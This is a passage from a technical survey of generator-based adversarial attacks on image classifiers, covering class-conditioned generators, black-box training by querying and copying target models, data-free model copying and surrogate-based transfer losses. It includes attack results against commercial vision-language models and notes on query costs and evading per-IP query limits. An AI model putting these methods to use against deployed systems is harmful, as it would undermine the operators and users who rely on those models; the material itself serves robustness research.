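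Han and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on CIFAR-10, using the same architecture, number of training steps and target class. Against ResNet-32, the single-class generator succeeded 99.7% of the time and the shared one 99.2%, although the shared one had spent only about a tenth of its training on that class. The shared generator transferred better to all three other classifiers. On VGG-16, for example, it succeeded 67.7% of the time, compared with 58.7% for the single-class generator. Han and colleagues consider this proof that competition between target classes makes the network learn more general features, but the result would also fit other explanations, such as less overfitting because each class gets less training.

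### AI-GAN

*AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) extends AdvGAN by giving the generator a randomly drawn target class along with the clean image. It keeps AdvGAN's discriminator.

Here the discriminator has a second output, which predicts the true class of each altered image. It trains on the generator's images and on adversarial examples from PGD, so it becomes a classifier with some resistance to attack. The generator's loss has three parts, which train it to make the target model output $t$, make the discriminator's second output give $t$ as well, and make the image pass as clean. *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (2021), a longer version of the paper by Bai and colleagues, also describes how they pre-train the generator's encoder without labels.

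On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, AI-GAN's attack success rate averaged over target classes was 99.1% against one classifier and 98.5% against another. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the average was 95.4% against ResNet-32 and 95.8% against Wide ResNet-34. Success against Wide ResNet-34 ranged from 88.9% for the hardest target class to 98.9% for the easiest.

Bai and colleagues compare these results with 99.3% for AdvGAN on ResNet-32 and 94.7% on Wide ResNet-34. Xiao and colleagues originally reported 94.7% on ResNet-32 and 99.3% on Wide ResNet-34, so the columns seem to have been swapped. Against the original figures, AI-GAN is 0.7 points ahead on ResNet-32 and 3.5 points behind on Wide ResNet-34. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the label, because AI-GAN also changes the discriminator and the encoder.

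AI-GAN also reached 90.5% and 87.8% against two classifiers on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 92.9% on 50 randomly selected ImageNet classes. Bai and colleagues describe this as the first time a GAN-based attack of this kind had scaled to ImageNet. MAN, which has no discriminator, had already covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes, though under a looser limit.

### A thousand classes in one network or twenty

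The Content-aware Adversarial Attack Generator (CAG) of Phan, Xie and colleagues (2020) learns a grid of numbers for each class, the same size as the image. It attaches the grids for the true and target classes to the input image as if they were extra colour channels. After training on CIFAR-10, the grids for similar classes, such as car and truck or dog and cat, were similar, although one-hot labels don't indicate which classes are alike.

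CAG takes up 222 MB for all of ImageNet, whereas 1,000 separate generators would need about 30 GB. The network accounts for 30 MB of the 222 MB, and the grids take up the other 192 MB. Storage still grows with the number of classes, but by about 0.2 MB per class instead of 30 MB.

CAG also adds a third extra channel, a heat map of the image regions that most support the true class. To compute it, the attacker must run a classifier on every new image. This classifier need not be the target model, since Phan and colleagues used ResNet-18 throughout.

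*Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) reports that success drops when one generator has to handle too many classes, so it divides ImageNet's 1,000 classes among 20 generators of 50 classes each. Its method, C-GSP, passes the one-hot label through a small network, copies the resulting vector across the feature maps, and limits the output with $\epsilon\tanh$.

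How the classes are grouped matters, because generators trained on similar classes converged and transferred worse than those trained on varied ones. Yang and colleagues describe each class by its weights in the last layer of the classifier and compute a similarity $s$ for every pair. They then draw groups with a probability proportional to the determinant of the group's similarity matrix. For a group of two, that is

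$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2$$

A pair with similarity 0.9 gets a value of 0.19, and a pair with similarity 0.1 gets 0.99, so the dissimilar pair is about five times as likely to be assigned to the same generator. Similar classes, such as two breeds of terrier, would usually go to different generators.

### What a class loses by sharing

The table compares shared generators with generators trained for a single class. All success rates are for white-box access, and the AdvGAN figures are in their original order.

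| Shared generator | Target model | Classes per network | Single-class success | Shared success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAN | ResNet-32 (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| AI-GAN | ResNet-32 (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 94.7% | 95.4% |
| AI-GAN | Wide ResNet-34 (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| C-GSP | Inception v3 (ImageNet) | 8 | 94.2% | 93.4% |
| C-GSP | ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | 8 | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| CAG | Average of three (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 98.1% | 97.7% |

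The loss is at most 3.5 points and often under one. Only the MAN row compares the same design with and without a variable label. For CAG, Phan and colleagues trained single-class generators for five classes, because training 1,000 was impractical, and tested CAG on the same five. On classes chosen at random from all 1,000, CAG averaged 97.1%.

Sharing a generator among target classes may lower the success rate more when the attack has to transfer to other models. With Inception v3 as the surrogate model and eight target classes, C-GSP had an average success rate of 51.1% on six other classifiers, compared with 45.1% for eight single-class generators of an older design. With 20 generators covering all 1,000 classes, the average fell to 29.1%. Some of that drop may come from harder target classes, since the eight-class test used a fixed selection.

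CAG's much higher figure, 93.4% on unseen classifiers for all 1,000 classes, isn't directly comparable because Phan and colleagues trained on three classifiers at once, and the unseen ones were closely related to those three. The perturbations may also have been larger. To match their size on CIFAR-10, Phan and colleagues ran PGD with a limit of 0.1, which would be about three times the usual budget on the 0-to-1 scale.

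An attacker targeting one class can start from a shared generator and specialise it. Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, replace the one-hot label with a description such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with captions, turns the description into a vector. To specialise the generator, they fix the description and continue training for that class alone. For some classes this helped little or even lowered the success rate, because the perturbation concentrated on a few regions of the image. Masking random patches of the perturbation during training fixed the problem, and the specialised generators then beat existing single-class methods. The gain from extra training suggests that the shared generator was not as effective as it could be for every class.

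### From a label to an example image

A one-hot label can't direct a generator to a class that was missing from training, because the weights attached to that class's position are always multiplied by zero during training, so they receive no gradient and keep their random starting values. In *Any Target Can be Offense* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a C-GSP generator trained on 200 ImageNet classes made ResNet-50 predict unseen target classes 0.05% of the time, about as often as clean images do by accident.

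The generator of Sun and colleagues, GAKer, takes a picture of the target class instead of a label. A frozen network $h$, a classifier without its final layer, turns the picture $x_t$ into features, and GAKer feeds these into every block of a U-Net that processes the clean image. The main loss is the cosine distance between the features of the altered image and those of the picture:

$$1 - \frac{h(x')\cdot h(x_t)}{\|h(x')\|_2\,\|h(x_t)\|_2}$$

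This formula contains no class label, so it does not restrict the generator to the classes it trained on. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, GAKer made ResNet-50 predict the target class 41.7% of the time for classes unseen in training. This is far above zero but well below the 93% or more that C-GSP reached on classes it had trained for, with the same budget but against different target models.

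Li, Ma and Jiang (2025), in *AIM*, also use an example picture, which they call the guiding image, but mainly to improve transfer. At several layers of the generator, their module resizes the guiding image to fit the feature maps and computes a scale $a$ and a shift $b$ from it by convolution:

$$M' = (1 + a)\,M + b$$

This combines the multiplication and addition used in the two versions of MAN. In MAN the label sets one number per feature map, but here $a$ and $b$ can differ at every position, so the generator also gets information about shapes and where they are.

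The loss pulls the altered image's logits and its features at a middle layer towards those of the guiding image and away from those of the clean image. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the average success rate over ten classifiers was 16.5% with the logit terms alone, 42.1% with the feature terms alone, and 61.5% with both.

The choice of guiding image also matters. For one target class, the great grey owl, randomly chosen images averaged 57.2%, while two hand-picked images gave 62.6% and 65.1%. Li and colleagues trained generators for only three target classes and did not test others, so AIM is weaker evidence than GAKer that an example image can replace retraining.

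### AnyAttack

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) train *AnyAttack* on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images from the web, and use any image as the target instead of a class. They attack vision-language models, which take images and text together and can, for example, describe a photograph.

A frozen CLIP encoder $E$ turns the target picture $x_i$ into a vector $z_i$ of 512 numbers. The generator turns $z_i$ into a perturbation of at most 16/255 per pixel, which the attacker adds to an unrelated picture. The encoder then processes the altered picture and outputs $z'_i$, which should match $z_i$. Over a batch of $n$ pictures, the loss is

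$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z'_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(z_i\cdot z'_j/\tau)}$$

This is the cross-entropy again, with the batch in place of the list of classes. Each altered picture should match its own target better than the other altered pictures do. The temperature $\tau$ falls from 1 to 0.07 early in training. An advantage of 0.1 in similarity multiplies a term by 1.1 when $\tau$ is 1 and by 4.2 when $\tau$ is 0.07, so the generator has to make finer distinctions as training goes on.

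The generator never receives the picture it is going to alter, so its output for a given target picture is a universal perturbation that the attacker can add to any photograph. *VisInject* (2026) uses the published weights this way without retraining, and points out that the attacker can choose a target picture but has no direct way to choose the words that the model outputs.

After pre-training, Zhang and colleagues fine-tune the generator on a smaller dataset, either with CLIP alone or with CLIP and two other image encoders. The table compares both versions with the best per-image attack the team tested. The retrieval rows show how often, on average, models matched the altered picture with captions of the target picture. The last row is for a task in which a model classifies how a picture relates to a sentence.

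| Test | Best per-image attack | AnyAttack, CLIP only | AnyAttack, three encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 20.9% | 26.2% | 35.9% |
| Retrieval, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 15.2% | 17.3% | 33.7% |
| Picture and sentence | 24.8% | 17.5% | 44.8% |

Even after pre-training on hundreds of millions of images, the generator trained through one encoder transferred only moderately, and in the last test it did worse than a per-image attack. Adding two more encoders roughly doubled the success rate in two of the three tests. Conditioning on a label or a picture lets the attacker change the target without retraining, but the generator still uses gradients from the encoders or classifiers in training to learn what fools a model.

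The attack had some success against two small commercial models from 2024. Zhang and colleagues altered 100 pictures and asked each model whether the target picture's caption was relevant to them. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the caption "highly" or "partially" relevant for 31% of the pictures and GPT-4o mini for 38%, compared with 5% and 28% for the best per-image attack. Two weaker attacks scored between 0% and 2%, so the models rarely gave these ratings by chance. But "partially relevant" is a weak criterion for a targeted attack. A stricter test would count only descriptions that name what is in the target picture.

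## Black-box training by copying the target model through queries

An attacker with black-box access can send an altered image $x'$ to the target model $f$, read the output $f(x')$ and compute the fooling loss. But training the generator $G$ also requires $\partial f/\partial x'$, how much the output changes for a small change to each pixel, and a query does not return this derivative. Without it, backpropagation cannot carry the gradient of the fooling loss through $f$ to the generator's weights.

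A variant of *GENADA* runs an iterative gradient attack once on every training example, stores the perturbations, and trains a generator to reproduce them. Training the generator then needs no gradients from the target model, but computing the stored perturbations does, so this doesn't help an attacker who never had white-box access.

### Training from rewards

In a footnote, Baluja and Fischer mention another option, which they did not test: REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm by Ronald Williams that learns from rewards alone. The generator would output a probability distribution over perturbations, $\pi_\theta(\delta\,|\,x)$, instead of a single one. The attacker draws a perturbation from it, queries the target model with $x+\delta$, and turns the answer into a reward $R$ that is high when the attack works. The gradient of the expected reward is

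$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\delta\,|\,x)\right]$$

The right-hand side contains the generator's gradient but not the target model's. Each update makes a sampled perturbation more likely if its reward was positive and less likely if it was negative.

The estimate is noisy because a single reward reflects thousands of pixel changes without showing which ones helped. Suppose the reward is the sum of $n$ pixel changes, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. The true gradient with respect to each mean is 1. An estimate from one query is correct on average but has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n+1}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the noise is about 55 times as large as the gradient, and reducing it to the size of the gradient takes roughly 3,000 queries. A generator can average out some of this noise over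 many images because they all update the same weights, but every sample still requires a query.

Training is even harder when the target model returns only labels. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) uses REINFORCE to make a text classifier perform a different task, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. In a targeted attack on images, this kind of reward would almost always be −1 early in training, and it would not distinguish near misses from other failures.

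Recent methods get more out of each query by training a critic, a small network that predicts the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) presents RIBA, an attack that stores every perturbation it has tried along with its reward. After each query, RIBA updates the critic 40 times on the stored pairs, then uses the critic's gradient to update the distribution of perturbations 120 times. It fooled a ResNet-18 on all 9,498 CIFAR-10 test images that the model had classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and an average of 107 queries per image. The reward compares the logarithms of class probabilities, which magnifies small changes in the output. Without the logarithms, the average rose to 579 queries in a smaller test.

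RIBA starts afresh for every image, so it is not a generator. *SEBA* (2025), which attacks policies that choose actions from images, does train a perturbation generator. The generator learns to lower the future reward that a "shadow critic" predicts for the policy. In *Adversarial Agents*, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) use an attacker that learns from its earlier attempts, so it also carries experience from one image to the next.

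AdvGAN's black-box version trains a copy to predict the target model's whole output. A critic is also a substitute for the target model with usable gradients, but it predicts only one number.

### Static and dynamic distillation

The simpler version is static distillation. The attacker sends a set of images to the target model, records the answers, and trains a distilled copy $\hat f$ to reproduce them:

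$$\min_{\hat f}\ \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(\hat f(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, with the target model's output in place of the true label. The attacker then freezes the copy and trains AdvGAN against it as with white-box access.

The copy learns only from clean images, yet the generator uses it to predict what happens to altered ones. The copy may be badly wrong there, and training steers the generator towards such mistakes, because a perturbation that fools only the copy lowers the loss just as well. Dynamic distillation corrects the copy as the generator learns. In round $i$, Xiao and colleagues take two steps:

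1. They hold the copy $\hat f_{i-1}$ fixed and update the generator and discriminator:

$$G_i, D_i = \arg\min_G \max_D\ \left[L_{\text{fool}}^{\hat f_{i-1}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta L_{\text{hinge}}\right]$$

2. They query the target model with the new generator's outputs and retrain the copy on clean and altered images together:

$$\hat f_i = \arg\min_{\hat f}\ \left[\mathbb{E}_x H\big(\hat f(x), f(x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x H\big(\hat f(x+G_i(x)),\, f(x+G_i(x))\big)\right]$$

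Both networks start each round from their previous weights.

The earlier example of two linear classifiers shows the difference. Let $v = (2, 1, -1, -2)$ be the target model and $w = (2, -1, 1, -2)$ the copy. Both give a score of 2 to the only input queried so far, $x = (1, 0, 0, 0)$, so the copy looks perfect. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, the best attack on the copy changes $x$ to $(0.4, 0.6, -0.6, 0.6)$, which still scores 0.8 on the target model, so the attack fails.

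Under dynamic distillation, the attacker queries the target model with this failed example and gets a score of 0.8. The smallest change to the copy's weights that fits both query results gives about $(2, 0.33, -0.33, -0.67)$. Every weight now has the right sign, but the last three are still the wrong size. The best attack on the new copy produces $(0.4, -0.6, 0.6, 0.6)$, which lowers the target model's score to −1.6 and changes its label. A copy of a deep network can be wrong in far more directions, so it needs many such corrections.

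The table gives the targeted success rates, with the semi-white-box results for comparison.

| Data | Target model | Static copy | Dynamic copy | Semi-white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Model A | 30.7% | 93.4% | 97.9% |
| MNIST | Model B | 66.6% | 90.1% | 97.1% |
| MNIST | Model C | 87.3% | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 10.3% | 78.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-34 | 13.3% | 81.8% | 99.3% |

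Static copying did best against model C, whose architecture Xiao and colleagues also used for the copy. A shared architecture probably helps, because two networks of the same design are more likely to behave alike between the points where their outputs match. But it can't fully explain the results, since the success rates against models A and B differ by 36 points and neither model shares the copy's architecture. A shared architecture also isn't enough without the target model's outputs. An ATN succeeded only 15.7% of the time on a second classifier of the same design, though under a different limit on the perturbation.

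Dynamic distillation closes most of the gap to white-box access. It also uses more queries than static distillation, and Xiao and colleagues did not test a static copy trained with the same number, so some of the improvement might come from the extra data. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because the two methods differ by nearly 70 points on CIFAR-10.

AdvGAN's black-box attack still depends on transferability, although Xiao and colleagues say it can work "without depending on transferability". The generator's gradients come from a copy of the target model, and its perturbations then have to work on the target itself. Dynamic distillation makes transfer more likely by fitting the copy to the target at the points the attack uses.

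### Black-box results against defended models

The black-box version succeeded on 10% to 24% of images when tested against adversarially trained models. Xiao and colleagues copied model B for MNIST and a ResNet for CIFAR-10. The numbers in brackets are for the better of FGSM and an optimisation-based attack, both made on a different undefended model and transferred without queries.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
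|---|---|---|
| FGSM training | 11.5% (3.5%) | 16.0% (13.6%) |
| Ensemble training | 10.3% (3.4%) | 12.5% (10.5%) |
| Iterative training | 12.2% (2.5%) | 24.3% (23.0%) |

AdvGAN performed best in all six cases, but it was the only method that could query the target model. On CIFAR-10, the queries gave it an advantage of only one to two and a half points.

On MNIST, the black-box generator fooled the defended versions of model B more often than the semi-white-box generator, which succeeded 5.8% to 7.2% of the time. A generator trained against a changing copy may fit any single set of weights less closely, which would help its perturbations transfer to the defended model. On CIFAR-10, though, the black-box generator was slightly worse in all three cases.

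As in the semi-white-box test, the attacker does not know about the defence. This is odd for a black-box attack, because in practice an attacker who can query a deployed model queries it with its defences in place, and so copies the defended model. This could raise the success rate, but it is uncertain by how much. RIBA queried a defended model directly and fooled one of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers on only 18 of 100 images. PGD with full access to gradients did no better, so the attack on that model was limited by the model's robustness, not by the lack of gradients.

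### Counting the queries

Xiao and colleagues do not report how many queries dynamic distillation took. The number depends on the attacker's images, $N$, and the number of rounds, $R$. The attacker can store the answers for clean images, which never change, but has to query every altered image again in each round:

$$\text{queries} = N + N R = N(1+R)$$

With 10,000 images and 50 rounds, both assumed for illustration, this comes to 510,000 queries. Each new target model requires repeating the process. AdvGAN trains a separate generator for each target class, so covering all ten CIFAR-10 classes from scratch would take about 5 million queries. Reusing the first copy, or giving the generator the class as an input, should reduce that considerably.

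In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, Huang and Zhang object that dynamic distillation needs many queries for each target model and "may not be practical for real applications". Their attack trains a generator on other models, then queries the target model to search over the generator's input codes.

The advantage of copying the target is that the generator needs no more queries after training. The 510,000 training queries therefore average 510 per image for 1,000 images and about 5 per image for 100,000. RIBA averages 107 queries per image, so the same total would cover about 4,800 images. The comparison is rough because RIBA accepts any wrong label and succeeded every time, whereas AdvGAN's 78.5% success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet is for a chosen label.

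Half a million queries may cost little. Oracle lists image classification at $0.25 per 1,000 images, or about $128 for 510,000. Google Cloud's *Vision API Product Search pricing* lists a related service, which finds products in pictures, at $4.50 per 1,000 predictions after the first 1,000 each month, or about $2,290 for the same number.

Query limits could matter more than price. At 1,000 queries a day, 510,000 would take almost a year and a half, and the owner might update the model in the meantime. *DST* (2022) notes that many online platforms count the queries from each IP address as a defense.

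An attacker who copies the target model can send different pictures throughout, avoiding the runs of near-identical queries that can reveal a per-image attack. Dynamic distillation loses part of this advantage because, in the assumed case, it sends the target model 51 similar versions of each picture, although thousands of other queries separate one version from the next.

### Copying without the original data

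Xiao and colleagues trained the copy on images that the target model had not seen. The attacker still needed thousands of suitable images. Handwritten digits are easy to find, but medical scans, for example, are much harder. Data-free copying uses synthetic images instead.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, train a second network to make the query images from random noise. This image maker produces whole pictures, not perturbations. It plays a game against the copy: the copy learns to match the target model's answers, while the image maker looks for pictures on which the two disagree. If $d$ is the size of the disagreement, the copy minimises $d$ and the image maker minimises

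$$e^{-d} + 0.2\, H\big(\hat f(M(z,n)),\, n\big)$$

where $M(z,n)$ is a picture made from noise $z$ for class $n$. The second term pushes the image maker to cover every class, since it might otherwise settle on a few. The ideal check would be whether the target model assigns the picture to class $n$, but that would require the target model's gradient, so the loss uses the copy instead.

The resulting copies were poor classifiers but still useful for attacks. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 copy trained on probabilities from the target model, VGG-16, classified only 25% of test images correctly. Untargeted attacks made on this copy with BIM, an iterated form of FGSM, still fooled the target 59.7% of the time, compared with 59.2% for attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the real CIFAR-10 images. When the copy was a VGG-13, a close relative of the target, the success rate was 93.1%, which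 again suggests that a similar architecture helps. But FGSM on the same VGG-13 copy succeeded only 6.9% of the time, so the benefit depends on the attack.

DaST took up to 20 million queries, 40 times the assumed total for AdvGAN. It also produces only a copy of the target model, so an attacker who wanted a generator would have to train one on the copy afterwards. Zhou and colleagues attacked their copies one image at a time.

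Later work needs far fewer queries. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports data-free copying with fewer than 40,000 queries, though it measures how well the copy imitates the target model, not how well attacks transfer. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does test attacks. The researchers generate 200,000 images with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, instead of training two networks against each other. Their prompts include "a photo of a" followed by a class name.

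Since each prompt supplies a label, the copy can learn from these pictures before the attacker sends any queries. On CIFAR-10, the copy reached 80.6% accuracy before any queries and 87.9% after 200,000, compared with about 93% for the target model. So most of the copy's accuracy comes from the public image generator. This works only if the attacker knows the classes and the image generator can draw them, which is a reasonable assumption for aeroplanes and frogs but less so for a factory's own defect categories.

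With 150,000 queries and a perturbation limit of 8/255, untargeted BIM attacks crafted on this copy fooled the CIFAR-10 target model 98.7% of the time when the target returned probabilities. DaST reached 12.5% with the same number of queries.

### When the target model returns only labels

A probability vector also shows how close the other classes came. With labels alone, the outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) both become "class 1". The distillation formula still works with a one-hot vector for $f(x)$, but each query provides less information. Xiao and colleagues report no label-only test of AdvGAN, so the best evidence comes from data-free copying. All the figures below are for untargeted BIM attacks on the copy.

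| Method | Target model | Labels only | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaST | MNIST classifier | 64.6% | 96.4% |
| DaST | CIFAR-10 classifier (VGG-16) | 28.4% | 59.7% |
| DaST | Online digit classifier on Microsoft Azure | 98.4% | 96.4% |
| Diffusion images | CIFAR-10 classifier | 70.8% | 98.7% |

In three of the four rows, training the copy on labels alone lowers the result by about 30 points. On Azure, the label-only copy does better. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Azure model, with 91.9% accuracy on MNIST, was so simple that the copy trained on probabilities overfitted. The label-only copy also took 20 million queries to converge instead of 2 million, which may have helped it.

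The 70.8% for diffusion images is hard to reconcile with another result from Shi and colleagues, in which the success rate rose from 68.8% with 10,000 queries to 99.3% with 200,000. The copy's accuracy in that test matches the accuracy in their label-only experiments. If the test did use only labels, the 50,000 extra queries would have to account for the rise from 70.8% to 99.3%. Either way, withholding probabilities seems to make copying less efficient without preventing it.

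### Contract And Conquer

None of these methods can promise that an attack on the copy will work on the target model. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, prove that it must, under certain conditions. Their method resembles dynamic distillation, but it attacks a single image and has no generator:

1. The attacker takes the image $x$ and the 299 most similar pictures from a random sample of 10,000, and queries the target model with all 300.
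2. A copy learns to reproduce the answers.
3. A gradient attack on the copy finds an adversarial example $z_j$ within a distance $\delta$ of $x$ (here $\delta$ is a number, measured in the L∞ norm).
4. The attacker queries the target model with $z_j$. If the attack fails, $z_j$ and its label join the copy's training data.
5. The next search may only move away from $z_j$ by $t$ times the distance between the last two attempts, where $t$ is slightly below 1. The process then returns to step 2.

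The proof relies on the search shrinking, so that each attempt lies closer to the previous one. After enough rounds, the copy's scores for two consecutive attempts can hardly differ, so it must give both the same label. That label is wrong, because the new attempt succeeded against the copy. It is also the label the target model gave the previous attempt, because the copy learned it from there. So the target model had already mislabelled the previous attempt, and the method should have stopped then.

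If the copy's scores change by at most $\gamma$ per unit of distance, and the copy fits every training answer with a margin of more than $\epsilon$ (a margin here, not the perturbation budget), the number of rounds needed is about

$$\frac{\ln(\gamma\delta/\epsilon)}{\ln(1/t)}$$

The proof depends mostly on the assumption that the attack on the copy succeeds in every round. If the target model labels everything within $\delta$ of $x$ correctly, the copy learns the correct label at each failed attempt, and once the search region is small enough, it contains nothing that fools the copy either. The assumption then fails, and the guarantee no longer holds. So the theorem does not imply that every model has an adversarial example near every image. Chistyakova and Pautov point out that an attacker can check the assumptions in practice, but this check happens during the attack, so the attacker cannot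 use it to find out beforehand whether the attack will work.

The guarantee also requires more rounds than the experiments allowed. They used $t = 0.99$ and, on ImageNet, a limit of 500 queries per image, which left 200 after the first 300. Even if each round used only one query, 200 rounds would shrink the maximum step only to about 13% of its starting size, so the bound would apply only if $\gamma\delta/\epsilon$ were below about 7.5. Each round actually tested ten candidates, which left about 20 rounds.

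The method fooled a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on all 100 ImageNet images tested for each, using labels alone and about 488 queries per image. That average is close to the query limit because, after a success, the method uses its remaining queries to look for a smaller perturbation. The perturbations were still large, with an average L∞ size of 0.15 for the ResNet and 0.17 for the transformer, compared with the usual ImageNet limits of 0.04 to 0.06. When the target model returned probabilities instead of labels, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.14.

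## Training on a surrogate model and attacking without queries

Dynamic distillation corrects the attacker's copy by querying the target model with each new batch of altered images. An attacker who cannot send queries has to train the generator on a surrogate model and hope that its perturbations transfer to the target. Since 2019, researchers have mostly changed the loss, while leaving the generator and the frozen classifier as they were, to try to stop the generator from fitting the surrogate's peculiarities.

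Unless stated otherwise, the results below are fooling rates on ImageNet photographs at an L∞ limit of 10 brightness levels.

### Measuring the change from the clean image

The usual untargeted loss is the cross-entropy of the altered image for its original label $y$, which training tries to raise. It ignores how the surrogate classified the clean image. The cross-domain attack (CDA) of *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* uses the change in each logit instead, $d_i = Z_i(x') - Z_i(x)$:

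$$L_{\text{rel}} = -\log \frac{e^{d_y}}{\sum_k e^{d_k}}$$

This is the relativistic cross-entropy, which rises when the logit for $y$ falls relative to the other logits, whatever the logits were for the clean image.

The two losses differ most when the surrogate is confident. Suppose a three-class surrogate gives both the clean image and the altered image the logits (10, 2, 0). The slope of the ordinary loss with respect to the first logit is $p_y(x') - 1$, or about −0.0004, so the generator gets almost no signal. The relativistic loss uses the differences between the altered and clean logits, which are all zero here, so the softmax gives each class one third and the slope is −0.67. Once the attack has lowered the first logit enough, both slopes approach −1 and the advantage disappears.

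With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and paintings as training images, the relativistic loss raised fooling rates on four other classifiers by 7 to 9 percentage points. On DenseNet-121, for example, the rate rose from 66.5% to 75.2%. The choice of surrogate still mattered a lot. A CDA generator trained against VGG-16 fooled VGG-16 itself on 99.6% of images and the closely related VGG-19 on 99.0%, but ResNet-152 on only 47.9%. A CDA generator trained against ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on 87.0%.

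### New pictures and new models

CDA is best known for a success rate of about 99% on ImageNet photographs after training on paintings or comics. The frozen classifier used in training was an ImageNet model, and the highest rates were against that same model or a closely related one, so this was not an attack on an unknown model. The result shows that an attacker with a suitable surrogate doesn't need the target model's training images.

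The same paper reports a much harder test, in which the surrogate is CheXNet, a DenseNet-121 trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. The attacker then has no model trained on ImageNet. The table compares the resulting generators with random noise of the same maximum size.

| Model under attack | Random noise | Trained on chest X-rays | Trained on paintings | Trained on comics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
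| VGG-19 | 23.6% | 40.8% | 47.1% | 48.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.1% | 22.0% | 31.5% | 33.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 17.1% | 20.5% | 29.0% | 31.8% |

Noise is a useful baseline because some labels change under almost any disturbance. The generators beat noise in all nine cases, but for chest X-rays on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 the difference was under 4 percentage points. The paper's conclusion gives rates of about 88% and 72% for this kind of attack, both at a limit of 32 brightness levels, where noise alone changed 61% of VGG-19's labels.

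Recent work also tests attacks on new data more often than on new target models. Awad and colleagues tested Tricker, their 2026 attack on detectors of AI-made pictures, on images from generators not used in its training. They call this transfer across generators, but the detector under attack stayed the same. The attack transferred less well for some pairs, such as the detector D³ with BigGAN images, while some altered images had better quality than in the white-box test.

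### Features from the middle of the network

Nakka and Salzmann, in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), removed the surrogate's output from the loss altogether. Their generator, LTP, tries to move the features at a middle layer $\ell$ as far as possible from those of the clean image:

$$\max_\theta\ \big\| f_\ell(x') - f_\ell(x) \big\|_2^2$$

Here $f_\ell(x)$ is the full set of feature maps at that layer, and clipping keeps $x'$ within the budget.

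The argument for a middle layer is based on what filters at different depths respond to. Nakka and Salzmann computed images that strongly activate individual filters in several convolutional networks. Filters near the input respond to colours and edges, and only a large perturbation changes their output much. Filters near the output respond to whole objects, which depend on the classes a network has learned. Filters in the middle respond to textures, which looked similar across architectures and even across tasks.

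A perturbation that disrupts a widely used texture feature can therefore affect another network, whatever weights that network uses to turn features into class scores. A loss on the surrogate's output doesn't specifically train the generator to disrupt such features. The generator can reduce the loss just as well by exploiting the surrogate's last few layers, whose weights are specific to that classifier.

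The results support this explanation for convolutional networks. Nakka and Salzmann trained generators against each of five classifiers and tested them on the other four. The table shows the average fooling rate on those four. GAP is the earlier method of Poursaeed and colleagues, which uses ordinary cross-entropy.

| Surrogate | GAP | CDA | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 55.5% | 58.5% | 71.6% |
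| SqueezeNet | 62.6% | 66.3% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.3% | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| Inception v3 | 88.0% | 91.4% | 94.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 94.9% |

LTP did best with every surrogate, but changing the surrogate often mattered more than changing the loss. For example, GAP with Inception v3 beat LTP with VGG-16 by 16 points. In a separate test with SqueezeNet, all three methods gained little from more than about 5,000 training images, so a good surrogate may help more than a large training set.

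LTP also transferred to object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture. With perturbations limited to 16 levels, its generators, trained against ImageNet classifiers, reduced the average score of four detectors from 62.7 to 9.3 (out of 100). GAP and CDA reduced it to about 14.5.

Nakka and Salzmann repeated the chest X-ray test and got an average of 68.5% for LTP, 59.0% for GAP and 50.0% for CDA, so CDA's relativistic loss did worse than GAP's ordinary one. Their figures are hard to reconcile with the original CDA results. For DenseNet-121 and a generator trained on paintings, they report 55.3% for CDA, nearly double the original 29.0%. They give no rate for random noise, so it is unclear how much of LTP's 68.5% noise of the same size would have achieved.

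### Classifiers for other tasks

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, consider an attacker who knows nothing about the target model's task. Their method, BIA, trains only on ImageNet photographs and ImageNet classifiers, then attacks classifiers of birds, cars, house numbers and so on. It minimises the cosine similarity between the clean and altered features:

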